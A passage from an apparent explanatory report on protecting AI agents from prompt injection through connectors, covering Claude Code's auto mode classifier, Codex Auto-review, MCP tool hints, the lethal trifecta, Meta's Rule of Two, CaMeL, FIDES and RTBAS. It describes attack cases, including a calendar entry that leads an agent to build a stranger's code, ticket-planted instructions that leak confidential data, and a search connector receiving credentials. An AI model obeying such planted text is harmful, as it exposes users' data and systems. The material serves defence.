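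These rules should stop the calendar attack. The classifier would receive a vague request to take care of some events, followed by a command to download and build code from an unfamiliar repository. The command matches a default block, and the request is too general to lift it. The classifier could apply the block without any information about the calendar entry that suggested the command. A developer who wrote the same entry as a reminder would also be blocked and would have to tell Claude which code to build. That is a small inconvenience, and it doesn't matter who wrote the entry because the decision depends on whether the user requested this particular action.

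The approach is weaker when the user requested the action and an outsider supplied only a detail. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice that contains a false account number, the payment matches the request, and a classifier that cannot read the invoice cannot check the number. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation when the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, because the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query or made it up.

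The user's existing "allow" rules may leave another gap. When it enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any that are broad enough to let any code run, such as a rule for all shell commands. The published list of suspended rules covers Claude Code's own shell tools, programming-language interpreters and a few similar cases, but does not mention connectors. An "allow" rule for a connector like Desktop Commander may therefore still let its commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic describes the suspension as best-effort and says any such list will be incomplete.

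When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next action. If Claude Code is running unattended, it skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the task. Auto mode also blocks an action if the classifier fails to produce a usable answer.

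Users can set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier enforces such a limit by rereading the conversation at each check. In a long session, Claude Code may summarise older messages and lose the limit, so Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anything that must never happen.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as a research preview for Team customers on 24 March 2026 and became generally available in Claude Code on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that day. Anthropic has since extended the default to every plan and cloud provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations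 that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, as do unattended runs in recent versions.

On 22 October, Anthropic updated *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to announce that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Auto mode was already the default in Claude Science, Anthropic's research application, where it lets the agent run code and call connectors without asking at each step.

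As a result, the reply to LayerX no longer describes Anthropic's whole position. In February the company treated the calendar case as a matter of what the user had installed and permitted. Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode lists prompt injection as one of four reasons an agent might do something dangerous, alongside excessive initiative, honest mistakes and a model with goals of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for excessive initiative and honest mistakes, but expects it to block dangerous actions whatever the cause.

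Anthropic justifies the new default partly with its own tests, in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. But it says auto mode does not guarantee safety and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

More recent changes have tightened some checks and loosened others. Anthropic has been moving the review from the user's computer to its servers. Since a release on 6 November, some sessions that cannot get a server review ask the user or deny the call instead of falling back on the built-in classifier. Three days later, Anthropic allowed mods, which are add-ons that Claude writes for itself, to switch on in auto mode without asking. A mod's tool calls no longer prompt the user, even if the user has an "ask" rule for them, but "deny" rules still apply.

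### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI released a comparable system for Codex, Auto-review, in April 2026. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent approval requests create their own risks because frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that allow almost any command, or approve things they do not understand.

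Codex runs in a sandbox and calls the reviewer only when an action needs approval, usually because the action would cross the sandbox's boundary. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's documentation.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What gets reviewed | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, including some connector calls |
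| Tool results | Withheld from the classifier | Relevant results included |
| The agent's own words | Withheld | Visible updates included, hidden reasoning withheld |
| Repeated refusals | Returns to asking the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The most important difference for trust between tools is how tool results are treated. OpenAI's reviewer could detect that a bank account number came from an invoice or that a command came from a calendar entry. But it also receives the outsider's text, which might mislead both it and the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that their testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

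They nevertheless hope that agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees. This may be the most attractive version of the case for equal tools. A company lets a human assistant both read letters from strangers and send payments, because it trusts the assistant to know that a letter is not an order from the boss. If a model had equally reliable judgment, fixed rules between its tools would mostly get in the way. The authors say agents have not reached this point, and Codex keeps its sandbox in the meantime.

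Anthropic does not rely entirely on judgment either. It says it uses sandboxes and network controls to set "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An agent cannot leak a password that never enters the sandbox, however confused the agent becomes. The boundary surrounds all the tools together, so they can remain equal inside it.

### Who answers for a combination?

Even a careful user consents to connectors one at a time, while the danger comes from combining them. Settings also mostly apply to one tool at a time. According to Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks*, administrators of a version of Claude Desktop for organisations can set each tool to "allow", "ask" or "blocked". None of these settings allows commands in general but restricts them when the agent has just read an outsider's text. An administrator who wants that protection has to set the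 command tool to ask every time, even when no outsider is involved.

Users can remove a combination of tools by switching a connector off for one conversation, which Anthropic's apps allow. With the calendar off, an invitation cannot reach the command tool through it. This works well for someone who already sees the danger, but the request in LayerX's demonstration needed the calendar, so the user would have had to think to switch off the command tool instead. Since 3 November, Claude Code has given some help by warning users when a new scheduled cloud task includes connectors they did not ask for.

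The best reply to the problem of combinations is that nobody needs to list them in advance. A reviewer like auto mode checks each action against the request, so it can let a calendar entry lead to a new folder but not to a download. A table of permitted pairs would struggle to separate these cases because both involve the same two connectors. But safety then depends on a model's judgment, and much less on the user's consent than Anthropic's original answer suggested.

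Roy Paz of LayerX instead calls for a shared-responsibility model that makes clear who is responsible for each layer. In cloud computing, for example, the provider typically secures the data centre and the customer secures what they run in it. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that AI tools need deep access to sensitive data to be productive, but that the companies providing them do not regard themselves as responsible for their users' security.

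For the calendar attack, users could be responsible for which connectors they install, and connector developers for whether their code works as described. Neither group can see a calendar entry become a command inside the host, so the company that makes the host would be responsible for checking that step.

Anthropic has taken on part of that job by making auto mode the default, and it no longer charges Pro, Max and Team users of Claude Code extra for the classifier. It has not said who bears the loss when the classifier is wrong. It advises users to review high-stakes actions themselves, which leaves the most dangerous cases to people who may not know that an outsider's text led to the command on the screen.

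## The case for ranking tools and limiting combinations

A host can treat tools unequally by labeling each one's risk and handling the risky ones more strictly, or by restricting which tools may work together in one session. Labels are already common in products, partly because a host can apply them without tracking what the agent has read.

### Four hints about each tool

Since March 2025, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server has been able to attach four true-or-false hints to each of its tools. The definitions and defaults below come from the MCP schema, and the example uses come from a March 2026 post on the MCP blog.

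| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a host might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, not just add them | True | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
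| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

If a server gives no hints, the host should default to the cautious assumption that the tool can change things, destroy them, do more damage when repeated and bring in text from outside. This is correct for a tool that runs commands, but a harmless tool is treated just as strictly until its developer labels it. Many servers still have no hints, and the blog post reports that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

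The scheme's weakness is that each server describes its own tools. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When developers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a flag it cannot trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore everything an untrusted server claims, even a tool's display title. The final version lets each host decide how much to rely on a hint, based on the information it has about the server.

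A false hint is mainly dangerous when it makes a tool look safer than it is. If an unknown server labels its tool destructive, accepting the label and asking the user does little harm, even if the label is wrong. But if the server falsely labels the tool read-only, a host that accepts the label may skip the one prompt that would have revealed the problem.

Some hosts try to make the hints trustworthy by checking them. OpenAI requires developers who submit an app for ChatGPT to label its tools correctly, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT treats any tool without the read-only hint as a write action, which needs confirmation by default. Most hosts do less. According to the blog post, they usually treat installation as the sign of trust, so they trust a connector someone added with one click as much as one a company wrote for its own staff.

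Accurate hints would not have changed much in LayerX's calendar attack. Both connectors worked as described, and the user had already allowed the command tool to run without approval. The most relevant hint was openWorldHint on the calendar, which is also the easiest to get wrong. A developer might reasonably consider a calendar a closed world because the tool reads only one person's account, even though strangers can add entries to it.

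### Settings for each tool

Hosts also let people set rules for individual tools, as in the Claude Desktop controls described earlier. On its Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic gives an organisation's owners similar choices ("Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked") for each connector tool or for a whole category, such as tools that write or delete. Members cannot override the owners' choice. An organisation might let Claude search and summarise e-mail but not send it.

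According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may let users choose to be asked every time, or to allow read actions, low-risk actions or, for some apps, all actions. Administrators can separately enable or disable an app's read and write actions. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, which compares several products, finds coarser controls in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where administrators can turn each source on or off and limit which users see it.

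A tool marked "Needs approval" may not always require the user's approval. Hartherz warns in *Claude*, a short guide to setting up read-only connectors, that such tools count as allowed in auto mode. If so, Anthropic's classifier makes the decision instead of the user. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes "ask" rules that still bring up a prompt, so the effect may depend on the app and the kind of rule.

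Blocking works well for an action the user never needs. In the earlier example of six data sources and four privileged actions, blocking one action removes six of the 24 paths. But a developer who fixes errors reported in an error tracker needs the command tool, and no setting allows its use with the error tracker but not with the calendar.

### Labels for trust and sensitivity

Several proposals would give hosts more information. The most ambitious, SEP-1913, comes from Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, whose companies found gaps in the existing hints when they used MCP in production. It would label a tool's results as well as the tool itself. This is useful because one mail search can return both a confidential memo from the user's employer and a message from a stranger.

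Morrow's summary in the discussion of the Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* (2025) lists labels for data that is sensitive, private, from the open world or possibly malicious, plus a record of where it came from. A server could label each search result separately. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes how the labels would carry forward during a session. Sensitivity could rise but never fall, a true-or-false label would stay true once any result had set it to true, and the record of sources would keep growing.

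The same account describes a simpler proposal, egressHint, which would mark tools that can send data out of the system. The current openWorldHint covers both reading what strangers write and sending data to them, so a host that wants to allow one and forbid the other cannot use it to tell them apart.

None of this is in the standard yet. A group formed in April 2026 to study the proposals, but under the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* it can only make recommendations. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July revision, lists no new tool hints. In late November, the protocol's index of proposals listed no new tool hint or trust label as accepted or final. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, and the protocol's roadmap of 16 November 2026 does not list trust and sensitivity labels as priorities. Proposals outside the priorities can still succeed, but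 they wait longer and face a higher bar.

A company that runs both the host and the servers doesn't have to wait, because MCP lets it attach private labels. Other companies' hosts would ignore these labels.

Even good labels only describe a risk, and something else has to act on them. The blog post states this limit and recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that data cannot leave. According to the Model Context Protocol, its security group relies mainly on interceptors for enforcement, components that can inspect or block messages in transit.

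### The same search, safe and unsafe

Labels on single tools are insufficient because a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has. If an agent can only search the user's e-mail, a hostile message can at worst mislead the user with a false answer. The same message can make the agent forward the user's private correspondence if it can also send e-mail, even though the search tool and its label are unchanged.

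In PromptArmor's customer support example, an agent has one connector that reads internal articles in Confluence, a company wiki, and another that reads and answers customers' tickets in Zendesk. A customer hides instructions in a ticket, and the agent looks up a confidential article and posts it as the reply. Either connector might pass a security review by itself.

Blocking every tool that writes would stop that reply but not every leak, because a search also sends data. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, examines ChatGPT's deep-research mode, in which an agent gathers material for ten minutes or more while nobody watches. OpenAI had tried to make custom connectors safe for this mode by accepting only those with exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch", neither of which could directly change or delete anything.

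Rehberger built a connector that met this requirement and recorded every query it received. He connected it to ChatGPT along with Linear, a service for tracking software tasks, and asked ChatGPT for a table of all open issues. He had planted instructions in Linear tickets and in his connector's description to make a leak more likely. ChatGPT read the tickets and sent sensitive details from them to his connector as search terms. In one query, it combined the name of a live service with that service's login credentials, having found the two in separate tickets.

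An old ticket that Rehberger had not meant to include also affected the run. It contained instructions he had written to test a different agent, and ChatGPT seemed to start looking for a way to post a message on Slack.

The "read-only" label on such a connector would be accurate by MCP's definition, since a search does not modify anything. But the label covers only damage to the user's data, not disclosure of it. MCP recommends that hosts show the user a tool's inputs before each call to prevent leaks, but this helps little when the agent makes many calls over ten minutes while the user is doing something else.

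Rehberger tested one product, did not report how often the leak occurred, and noted that some details might have changed since. He also planted the instructions himself, so his test does not measure how much data would leak without an attacker. But OpenAI documented at the time that ChatGPT could use information from connectors in its web searches, so some flow of private data into queries was part of the design.

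### The lethal trifecta

If the danger lies in combinations, a rule can address them directly. The best-known one comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who also coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all three of the following:

1. access to the user's private data
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
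3. the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

If an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, an attacker can plant instructions in the content that make the agent send the data out. Removing any one of these three capabilities prevents the attack. Willison observes that when researchers find such a leak in a finished product, the company usually blocks the route by which the data left. A user who combines connectors from several developers has no single company to do this. In 2025, Willison concluded that such users could stay safe only by avoiding the combination of all three capabilities.

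The three conditions describe what tools can do, so counting connectors is a poor way to check them. The GitHub connector that Invariant Labs attacked met all three by itself. An e-mail connector that can send messages does too. Web browsing usually meets two, because pages contain strangers' text and each request can carry data to the server. An assistant that can browse freely therefore meets all three if it can also read a private calendar, even if none of its tools seems powerful.

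An unrestricted command tool also meets two conditions, since it can read the user's files and send them over the network. The MCP blog post calls it the "linchpin" of the calendar attack for this reason. Adding any source of outside text meets the remaining condition.

Willison's rule is about data theft, however. A calendar entry that leads an agent to delete the user's files does serious harm without sending data to anyone.

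### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the conditions to cover such damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

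"Change state" includes deleting a file, making a payment or running a program. An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously. It must either start a new session with an empty context or have its actions checked by a person or another reliable method. By this standard, the agent in the calendar attack had all three properties, so its command should not have run without approval.

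Meta illustrates the choice with an e-mail assistant that a spammer tries to turn against its user. The developer can give up any one of the properties:

- Without A, the assistant reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends.
- Without B, it works in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive.
- Without C, it sends messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

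The test environment is no use to someone who wants help with real e-mail. Reading only friends' messages is more practical, but it is safe only if friends never forward a stranger's text and nobody has broken into their accounts. The last option probably suits most people best, because the assistant can still read everything and draft replies.

Meta's other examples show how a developer can restrict a property without removing it. A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, so it must ask the user before booking or paying. It may also visit only web addresses that a trusted source has returned, not ones it has composed itself. That restriction would have stopped one of the Gemini attacks described earlier, in which the phone's browser visited an address containing the titles of the user's meetings.

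An agent may also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access and loses its ability to communicate. The switch must go only one way because the agent's context still contains text written by strangers. If the agent regained its connection after reading internal data, the attacker would have all three properties over the course of the session, though never all at the same time.

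Meta warns that a design following the rule can still fail, for instance if the user approves a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. The rule is meant to supplement the usual principle of giving a program no more access than it needs. Meta also admits that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

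### Is it safe without private data?

The Rule of Two permits an agent to combine A and C as long as it lacks B. But an outsider who can make an agent act may cause harm even if there is nothing to steal. Willison quotes a stricter principle from a paper on design patterns for agents, which makes no exception for agents without private data: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its designers must make it "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions".

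A bot that maintains a public software project might read bug reports from anyone and be able to change the code. Everything in the project is already public, so the bot has no secrets to leak. But a false report could lead it to add harmful code to a program that thousands of people download.

Meta could answer that the project is a "sensitive system", so the bot has B and needs supervision. That reading is fair, and it fits Meta's explanation that an attack on an agent with only A and C should have "no meaningful impact". But it makes B include every system in which an unwanted change would matter. The rule then permits A with C only where the agent's actions are unimportant, which is close to the stricter principle. In practice, a developer may take B to mean only private data and wrongly consider the bot safe.

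One of Meta's examples is harder to reconcile with the stricter principle. A research assistant browses the web in a sandbox, without the user's logged-in accounts, and may fill out forms and send requests to any address. Text on a hostile page could still make it submit false complaints or post spam on other people's sites. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against the spread of spam. The people most at risk are outsiders, and a rule about the user's data does not cover their interests.

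### Lowering the agent's privileges

Willison's and Meta's rules can be applied before a session starts, based on what the agent will be able to do. Another rule depends on what the agent has read. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger who sends an e-mail has no right to run programs on the user's computer, so an agent that has read the e-mail should not have that right either. The rule came out of a public exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and David C of the NCSC endorses it as "attractively simple".

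The rule becomes precise if the host gives every source a trust level and every action a minimum level. Let Sₜ be the set of sources whose text has entered the session by step t, including the user, and let L(s) be the level of source s. The level of the session is then

ℓₜ = min { L(s) : s ∈ Sₜ }

and the host permits an action a only if ℓₜ ≥ r(a), where r(a) is the level that the action requires.

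Suppose, as an invented scale, that the user has level 3, a colleague 2, an outside acquaintance 1 and a stranger 0. Running a command requires level 3, because only the user may do that on the user's computer. Editing a folder that the whole team shares requires 2. Showing the user a summary requires 0. The request from the calendar attack then proceeds as follows:

| Step | Text that enters the session | Session level | Result |
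|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to check the latest events and take care of them | 3 | The agent could still run commands |
| 2 | The calendar returns the user's own reminder (3), a colleague's meeting (2) and a stranger's "Task Management" entry (0) | min(3, 3, 2, 0) = 0 | Only actions that require level 0 remain |
| 3 | None; the agent tries to download and build the stranger's code | 0 | The host refuses, since 0 < 3 |
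| 4 | None; the agent lists the events for the user | 0 | The host permits it, since 0 ≥ 0 |
| 5 | The user replies "thanks" | 0 | The command tool remains unavailable |

At step 3, the host decides by comparing two numbers, so the outcome no longer depends on the model's judgment, which the stranger's text may have completely confused. The last step guards against attacks like the one on Gemini, in which the user's "thanks" triggered the opening of the windows. A new message from the user cannot raise the minimum, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting for another turn. The user has to start a new session to get the command tool back.

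Without the stranger's entry, the level would have been 2, and the agent could have edited the team's folder but not run a command. If the user had written every entry, the level would have stayed at 3, and a developer's reminder to build some code would have worked. The rule depends on who wrote an entry, not on its wording, so it can distinguish that reminder from an identical entry by a stranger.

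The host therefore has to distinguish entries by who wrote them. MCP's present hints indicate at most that the calendar tool may return text from outside, so a host with only those hints would have to assign level 0 to everything in the calendar, including the developer's reminder. Labels on individual results, as in SEP-1913, would allow the distinction. If the host treated a stranger's entry as the user's own, the protection would be lost completely.

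A single scale also works poorly when people have different permissions instead of simply more or fewer. In the Azure DevOps attack, the person who wrote the pull request had access to one project and the reviewer had access to two. Neither "2" nor "3" expresses this. A more faithful version gives the session only those permissions that all its sources share:

P(session) = P(s₁) ∩ P(s₂) ∩ … ∩ P(sₙ)

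Here P(s) is the set of things source s may do. The attacker and the reviewer shared access only to the first project. After reading the attacker's pull request, the agent could no longer have opened the confidential pages in the second project.

Neither version fully prevents leaks through reading tools. Anyone may visit a public web page, so the rule, applied literally, would let an agent do so even at level 0. But if the agent read private documents earlier in the session, it can put their contents in the address or search terms, as ChatGPT did in Rehberger's test. The visit then sends the user's data to the page, which the stranger had no right to do.

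Closing this gap requires a second label, sensitivity, which rises to the highest level of anything the agent has read, while trust falls to the lowest. A host could then block outbound requests from any session that has read private data, a policy the MCP blog post gives as an example. Reading one calendar would often change both labels, because its entries are private and some come from strangers. After that, the agent could not run commands or search the web, even for a phrase the user had typed, unless the host labeled individual values instead of the whole session.

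## The case for tracking where data came from

A host can label each piece of data with its source and keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools, instead of giving the whole session one trust level. One agent could then have both a calendar reader and a command tool, because the labels would show which parts of a command came from the calendar.

### Two models and a controller

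In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, and the design assumes it may "go rogue at any moment". The controller carries out the calls and stores their results in variables.

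If the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the steps are as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest e-mail. The controller fetches it, stores the text as $VAR1 and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the real text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary.

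A hostile sentence in the e-mail can corrupt the summary, but the model that reads it cannot call any tools. Willison allows one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can pass on the answer after checking that it is one of those categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build than an ordinary assistant and worse to use, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would defeat its protection. Outside text could also manipulate the user, for example through a summary that asks them to paste a block of scrambled data into a website.

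Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness in this pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the address and document name, fetch the document and send it. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent then makes exactly the calls it planned, but sends the document to the attacker. The pattern protects the control flow (which calls happen and in what order) but not the data flow (which values go into them).

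### How CaMeL runs a plan

The same researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, designed CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") to protect both, and introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

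1. The privileged model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with one line to fetch the e-mail, one to extract the address and one to send the reminder.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program one operation at a time.
3. When the program needs something from the e-mail, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, here an e-mail address.
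4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Because the address came from the e-mail, it inherits the e-mail's tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. Fetching an e-mail is always allowed, but sending one requires a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

CaMeL's "capabilities" are these tags. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, they carry no rights. A tag only describes a value, and a separate policy determines what the agent may do with that value. But like the compiler's programmers in Hardy's solution, the privileged model specifies where each value goes before anything hostile could reach it, and it does this anew for every request.

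The separation also helps privacy. The company that provides the privileged model never receives the contents of the user's e-mail, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer.

The main burden is that someone has to write and maintain the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this and say that prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence that does not simply add more AI, but he is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires end users to think about security policies.

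### Six ways to give up some freedom

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, place both designs in a wider group. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current models, so they ask which limited agents can be. Each of their six patterns restricts the agent somewhat to protect it against prompt injection. The strict principle about untrusted input that Willison quotes comes from this paper.

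| Pattern | Restriction | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never receives their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of calls before reading anything | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as whether it is an invoice | Get its own document misclassified |
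| Dual model | The planner handles outside text only as variables | Corrupt the values in those variables |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program first | Corrupt the values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The host deletes the user's prompt once it has led to an action | Influence that action, but not the later reply |

The first five patterns deal mainly with what tools return, and the last deals with a hostile user or one who has pasted in a stranger's text.

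Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan contains two calls, one to read the calendar and one to e-mail the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the address, but it can rewrite the body of the message. CaMeL, the paper's example of code-then-execute, also uses tags that let a policy refuse a value because of its source, a protection the pattern alone lacks.

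Planning everything in advance rules out many useful tasks. A program can contain branches, but the model has to write every branch before it reads the calendar. Two other systems, FIDES and RTBAS, let the agent plan as it goes, so they need exact rules for what happens to a label when the agent combines several pieces of text.

### The arithmetic of labels

Those rules come from information-flow control, the practice of enforcing where data may go by means of labels that travel with it. Its standard model is fifty years old. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), gives each object a security class and writes A → B if information in class A may flow into class B. If a program computes a value from objects of classes A₁ to Aₙ and stores it in an object of class B, the flow is secure only if

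A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B

The operator ⊕ is the join, or least upper bound, which is the lowest class into which all the inputs may flow. Denning shows that a weaker rule would contradict itself. If a program could store a + b where a alone may not go, it could set b to zero and move a there anyway. In one of her examples, a record that combines medical and financial information may flow only into a file cleared for both.

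Denning's examples concern secrecy. Agents also need integrity labels, which record how far the host can trust a value's source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines both secrecy and integrity as lattices, using ⊑ for "may flow to" and ⊔ for the join.

| Label | Possible values | Result of combining two values |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | T (trusted) ⊑ U (untrusted) | T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input is enough |
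| Confidentiality | The set of people who may read the value | The intersection of the two sets |

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies the second rule to an inbox. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered e-mail. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who should not have the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, any reply it writes has the readers

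{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the host will not let the agent send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. Nobody in this example is attacking anyone. The rule prevents an honest mistake as well as a theft.

A host can then decide each call by checking two conditions. Let ℓ₀ be the label of the text the model used to choose the tool, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels of the arguments.

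- **Trusted action:** the integrity part of ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ is T.
- **Permitted flow:** if the call sends data d to recipients R, then R ⊆ readers(d).

The first condition keeps a stranger's words from triggering a privileged action. The second limits the damage if those words still trigger a message, because every recipient was already allowed to read its contents. A host can relax the first condition for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message body.

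### FIDES hides what would taint the planner

If the host applied these rules to an ordinary agent, one e-mail would taint the whole conversation, marking it as influenced by untrusted content. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to postpone this. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the planner's conversation. It shows the planner any part that would leave the conversation's label unchanged and replaces the rest with variables. For example, the planner might see an e-mail's verified sender address but only variable names for its subject and body.

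The decision to call a tool can be trusted even if one of the arguments is not. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise the top three e-mails and send the summary to a named person on Slack. The planner fetches the e-mails into a variable, has a quarantined model summarise them into a second variable, and sends that variable without reading the e-mails or the summary. Costa and colleagues call this task data-independent, because the same sequence of calls works whatever the e-mails contain.

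Other tasks are data-dependent. An agent that should create a calendar event only if an e-mail requests a meeting has to learn something from the e-mail. FIDES lets it do so in two ways:

- The planner can inspect the variable. It then reads the full text, but its conversation becomes untrusted and it loses access to actions that require a trusted decision.
- The planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as yes or no. It learns that one answer, then has the quarantined model put the date and participants into another variable, which it passes to the calendar tool unread.

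The host enforces the answer's format while the quarantined model generates it, so an attacker cannot put a sentence in a yes-or-no answer. FIDES also adds the format to the label. A policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse an untrusted string, because the outsider controls only one bit. This is a deliberate exception to Denning's rule, which would treat the bit as untrusted too.

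Microsoft has begun to put FIDES into products. In May, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The example is an agent that sorts public bug reports and can read and write files and post comments. After the agent has read a hostile report, the host still lets it open a file of passwords. The host then stops it from posting a comment, because the conversation contains private data and comments are public, and from writing a file, because the conversation contains a stranger's text. By default, the protection is stronger still, because the main model receives only a variable in place of the report.

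The same company has worked with GitHub to label the results that GitHub's MCP server returns. The server puts the labels in a general metadata field. It labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. An experimental version of GitHub's command-line agent uses these labels to block the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated through a public issue. But if an employee copied a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the report would be labeled as trusted.

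Missing labels are another weak point. According to the May announcement, if a developer forgets to label a tool, it counts as trusted and public. In Microsoft's documentation, the default for tool results is untrusted and public. This is safer because a forgotten label doesn't give a stranger authority, but unlabeled private data still counts as public.

### RTBAS redacts the conversation

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the observation that most of what an agent has read is irrelevant to its next step. The system keeps an ordinary conversation and temporarily hides parts of it.

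1. The host divides the conversation into regions, each with labels for integrity and confidentiality.
2. A screener estimates which regions the next step needs. It is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly a model's output depends on each part of its input.
3. The host joins the labels of the selected regions into a single label.
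4. The host redacts every region whose label does not fit within that one.
5. The model proposes a call from the text that remains. If the tool's policy accepts the label, the call runs, and if not, the host asks the user.

The screener can make mistakes without making the system unsafe, because neither kind of mistake lets the model read a stranger's words under a trusted label. If the screener overlooks a stranger's text, the host redacts that text and the model works without it. If it includes a stranger's text unnecessarily, the label becomes untrusted and the user gets an extra question.

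RTBAS still prompts the user whenever outside text legitimately influences what the agent does. In the paper's example, someone asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The website has to affect the shopping list, so RTBAS prompts the user before the agent buys anything.

Zhong and colleagues assume that developers supply correct labels, and they call this an open problem. Unlabeled regions count as public and trusted, so a developer who forgets to label the recipe site loses the protection.

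### What the guarantee covers

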